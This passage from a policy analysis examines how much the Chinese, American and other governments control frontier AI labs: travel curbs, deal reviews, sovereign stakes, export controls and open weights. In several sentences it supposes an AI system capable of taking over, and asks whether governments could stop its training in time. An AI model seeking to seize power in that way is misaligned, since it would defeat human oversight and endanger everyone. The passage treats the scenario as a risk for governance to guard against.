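Even then, he expects officials to start with tighter licensing, compulsory access and direct instructions. They would take formal ownership only if these failed.

Recent travel restrictions weaken the talent part of this argument. Since early 2026, some leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to travel abroad. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that this could make it harder for Chinese companies to recruit and lead ambitious engineers to move abroad earlier in their careers. In September, officials extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

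Beijing has therefore already accepted some damage to recruitment in return for control. The restrictions would also make a takeover less damaging, because researchers who can't leave China can't join an American lab. But they could resign, move to another Chinese company or put less effort into their work, so a takeover could still slow research.

Chinese authorities also made Meta undo its $2 billion deal to buy Manus, an AI agent company that had moved from China to Singapore. They reportedly barred two of the founders from leaving China during the investigation. The new registration rules cover such sales, so officials would no longer have to rely on their power to review investments.

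The Chinese government has accepted commercial damage on a larger scale before. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to late 2022, followed by a looser period when the government wanted growth. In the past, the government tightened control when it was confident about technology and loosened it when growth was weak. Carnegie thinks policy has become harder to predict because DeepSeek's success raised the government's confidence while the economy was weak.

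Other specialists see much more central direction than Triolo does. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes state institutions, elite labs and companies "mobilized in concert" towards AGI, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. In April 2025 Xi Jinping urged a nationwide mobilisation for self-reliance in AI, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. These accounts are evidence against the idea that labs mostly follow the market, but a state can set national goals without owning the companies that pursue them. DeepSeek's founder put about twenty times as much into its June funding as the national fund did, which is hard to reconcile with a fully state-run effort.

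Beijing could probably stop or redirect a training run against a lab's wishes, which is the stricter test of control. A founder who refused might lose his computing power, customers and freedom to travel. But no such order is publicly known, and the controls Beijing has announced are mostly about political content and keeping technology in China. Even with this much power over its labs, Beijing could fail to use it if it didn't recognise in time that a system was capable of a takeover.

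### States with smaller AI industries

Most other governments are trying to make sure they have AI at all. Kalash describes several approaches. They mostly give governments access to computing power or a share of the profits, although Kalash treats them all as steps towards public control.

| Government | What it does | What it gets | Control over a frontier lab's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Gives domestic companies public money and computing power, and may take a small stake in Sarvam AI | Indian models and perhaps some of the profit | None |
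| Gulf states | Invest sovereign wealth in AI | Returns, influence and perhaps earlier access | Little, as minority investors |
| European Union | Raises money for large public computing centres, called AI factories and gigafactories | Computing power for European researchers and companies | None over American or Chinese labs |
| United Kingdom | Treats data centres as critical national infrastructure | Better protection for the machines | None from this status alone |

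India's policy comes closest to a bargain with a lab. If Sarvam builds its models with public computing power, the government can ask for shares in return. It could also influence training by deciding which projects get computing power. But Sarvam is not a frontier lab, so this gives India no control over the systems most likely to be dangerous. When Kalash wrote about the stake in July 2026, it had been reported but not confirmed.

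Gulf investors have put money directly into frontier labs, with an Emirati investment in OpenAI and a Saudi holding in xAI. As minority shareholders, they can't normally overrule managers, although a lab that needs their next investment may listen to them. A government could have more control over a data centre in its territory, because it could cut off the electricity. A lab training there might lose a training run, but could start again in another country if it had a copy of the weights.

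For now, European computing centres mostly reduce dependence on foreign companies. They could eventually train a frontier model, which would give the governments that paid for them real influence over it. The British government has legal power over many of Google DeepMind's staff because the lab has its headquarters in London, but Alphabet owns the lab and could move much of the work elsewhere. Britain gets its best access to frontier models through its AI Security Institute's pre-release tests.

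### Would a Chinese project lead to an American one?

Triolo thinks a Chinese breakthrough is one of the shocks that could push Washington towards harder control. For a Chinese state project to cause an American one, Beijing would have to start it, Washington would have to notice, and US officials would have to decide that merging or taking over American labs was the best response.

There is no public evidence that China has merged its AI labs into a single project. A shortage of computing power could be a reason to do so. Epoch AI estimates cited by ChinaTalk put the largest Chinese training runs at about 2 × 10^25 operations, which is a fifth of the proposed export threshold. Beijing could pool the labs' chips to train a larger model than any of them could alone, but any claim that it will do so is conjecture.

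The predicted American response is also conjecture, though it has some support. Fear of a German bomb helped start the Manhattan Project, and in 2024 the congressional commission on China recommended a similar project for AGI. But the US government has not created one despite several years of Chinese progress. Even after DeepSeek's R1 model surprised the world in early 2025, the Trump administration mostly left American labs alone. Trump has used Chinese competition as an argument for lighter rules.

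A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai finds that the last three US administrations all saw China as their most important rival in AI. In its account, the first Trump administration tried to keep American technology from particular Chinese companies, Biden's focused on advanced chips and other essential inputs, and the second Trump administration also wanted the rest of the world to adopt American AI. All these policies targeted competitors or foreign customers and did not aim to take over American labs.

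Washington may also react less to a Chinese state project than people expect, because many American officials believe one already exists in practice. According to War on the Rocks, Washington has largely concluded that China's AI effort is deliberate state policy. If officials believed this and still left American labs in private hands, a formal merger in China might not change their minds, though evidence that the merged project had overtaken American labs probably would.

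There is better evidence that American actions influence Beijing. Chinese officials were worried about Mythos, and in the weeks around Washington's June order on Fable 5 they met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to the companies' best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. The October draft used the same computing threshold as Biden's 2023 order, and the ministry said it had consulted international practice. The two governments had similar worries anyway, so the timing doesn't prove that one copied the other. Beijing was also reacting over access to models rather than racing to nationalise labs.

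Triolo worries most that each government will mistake the other's oversight for a military programme. He says Chinese analysts see the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the company's engineers working inside the National Security Agency as proof that Washington won't let a lab's values or safety commitments override national security. He finds no evidence that Chinese labs are as deeply involved with their own armed forces, though such work could easily be secret.

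### What open Chinese models would leave outside Washington's control

Chinese labs often publish their model weights, and the US government couldn't recall those copies even if it took over every American lab. According to The Straits Times, by mid-2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 nearly matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Control over American labs would therefore do little to stop misuse that an open Chinese model already makes possible.

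US government control of American labs could still matter for the first takeover-capable system, which would probably appear in one of those labs if American companies kept their lead. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If officials stopped a dangerous American model and China carried on, a Chinese lab might build an equivalent within a year and publish the weights. The US government would gain time to prepare defences or negotiate, but not lasting control. It might gain somewhat more time if Chinese labs rely on copying American models, as American officials allege, because tighter security would then slow them too.

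Triolo plausibly expects American restrictions to drive foreign customers to Chinese models. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were already gaining market share through open models. But those models were also much cheaper, so the gain doesn't show that customers were avoiding American government control.

China's proposed export controls could reduce the supply of open-weight AI models. In *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, Shivam (2026) warns that Indian businesses could face uncertainty over future releases. The draft rules exempt technology that is already public, and officials promise simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. If they keep that promise, most Chinese models will probably stay open. If they refuse licences for the most capable ones,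 the US government will have fewer copies of Chinese models to worry about, but it will also know less about what Chinese labs can do.

An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would make control of American labs more useful, because stopping a training run would no longer simply help a Chinese competitor. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, has suggested an international AI body that could include China, modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. So far the two governments have agreed only to keep talking and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Neither has agreed to limit what its labs train.
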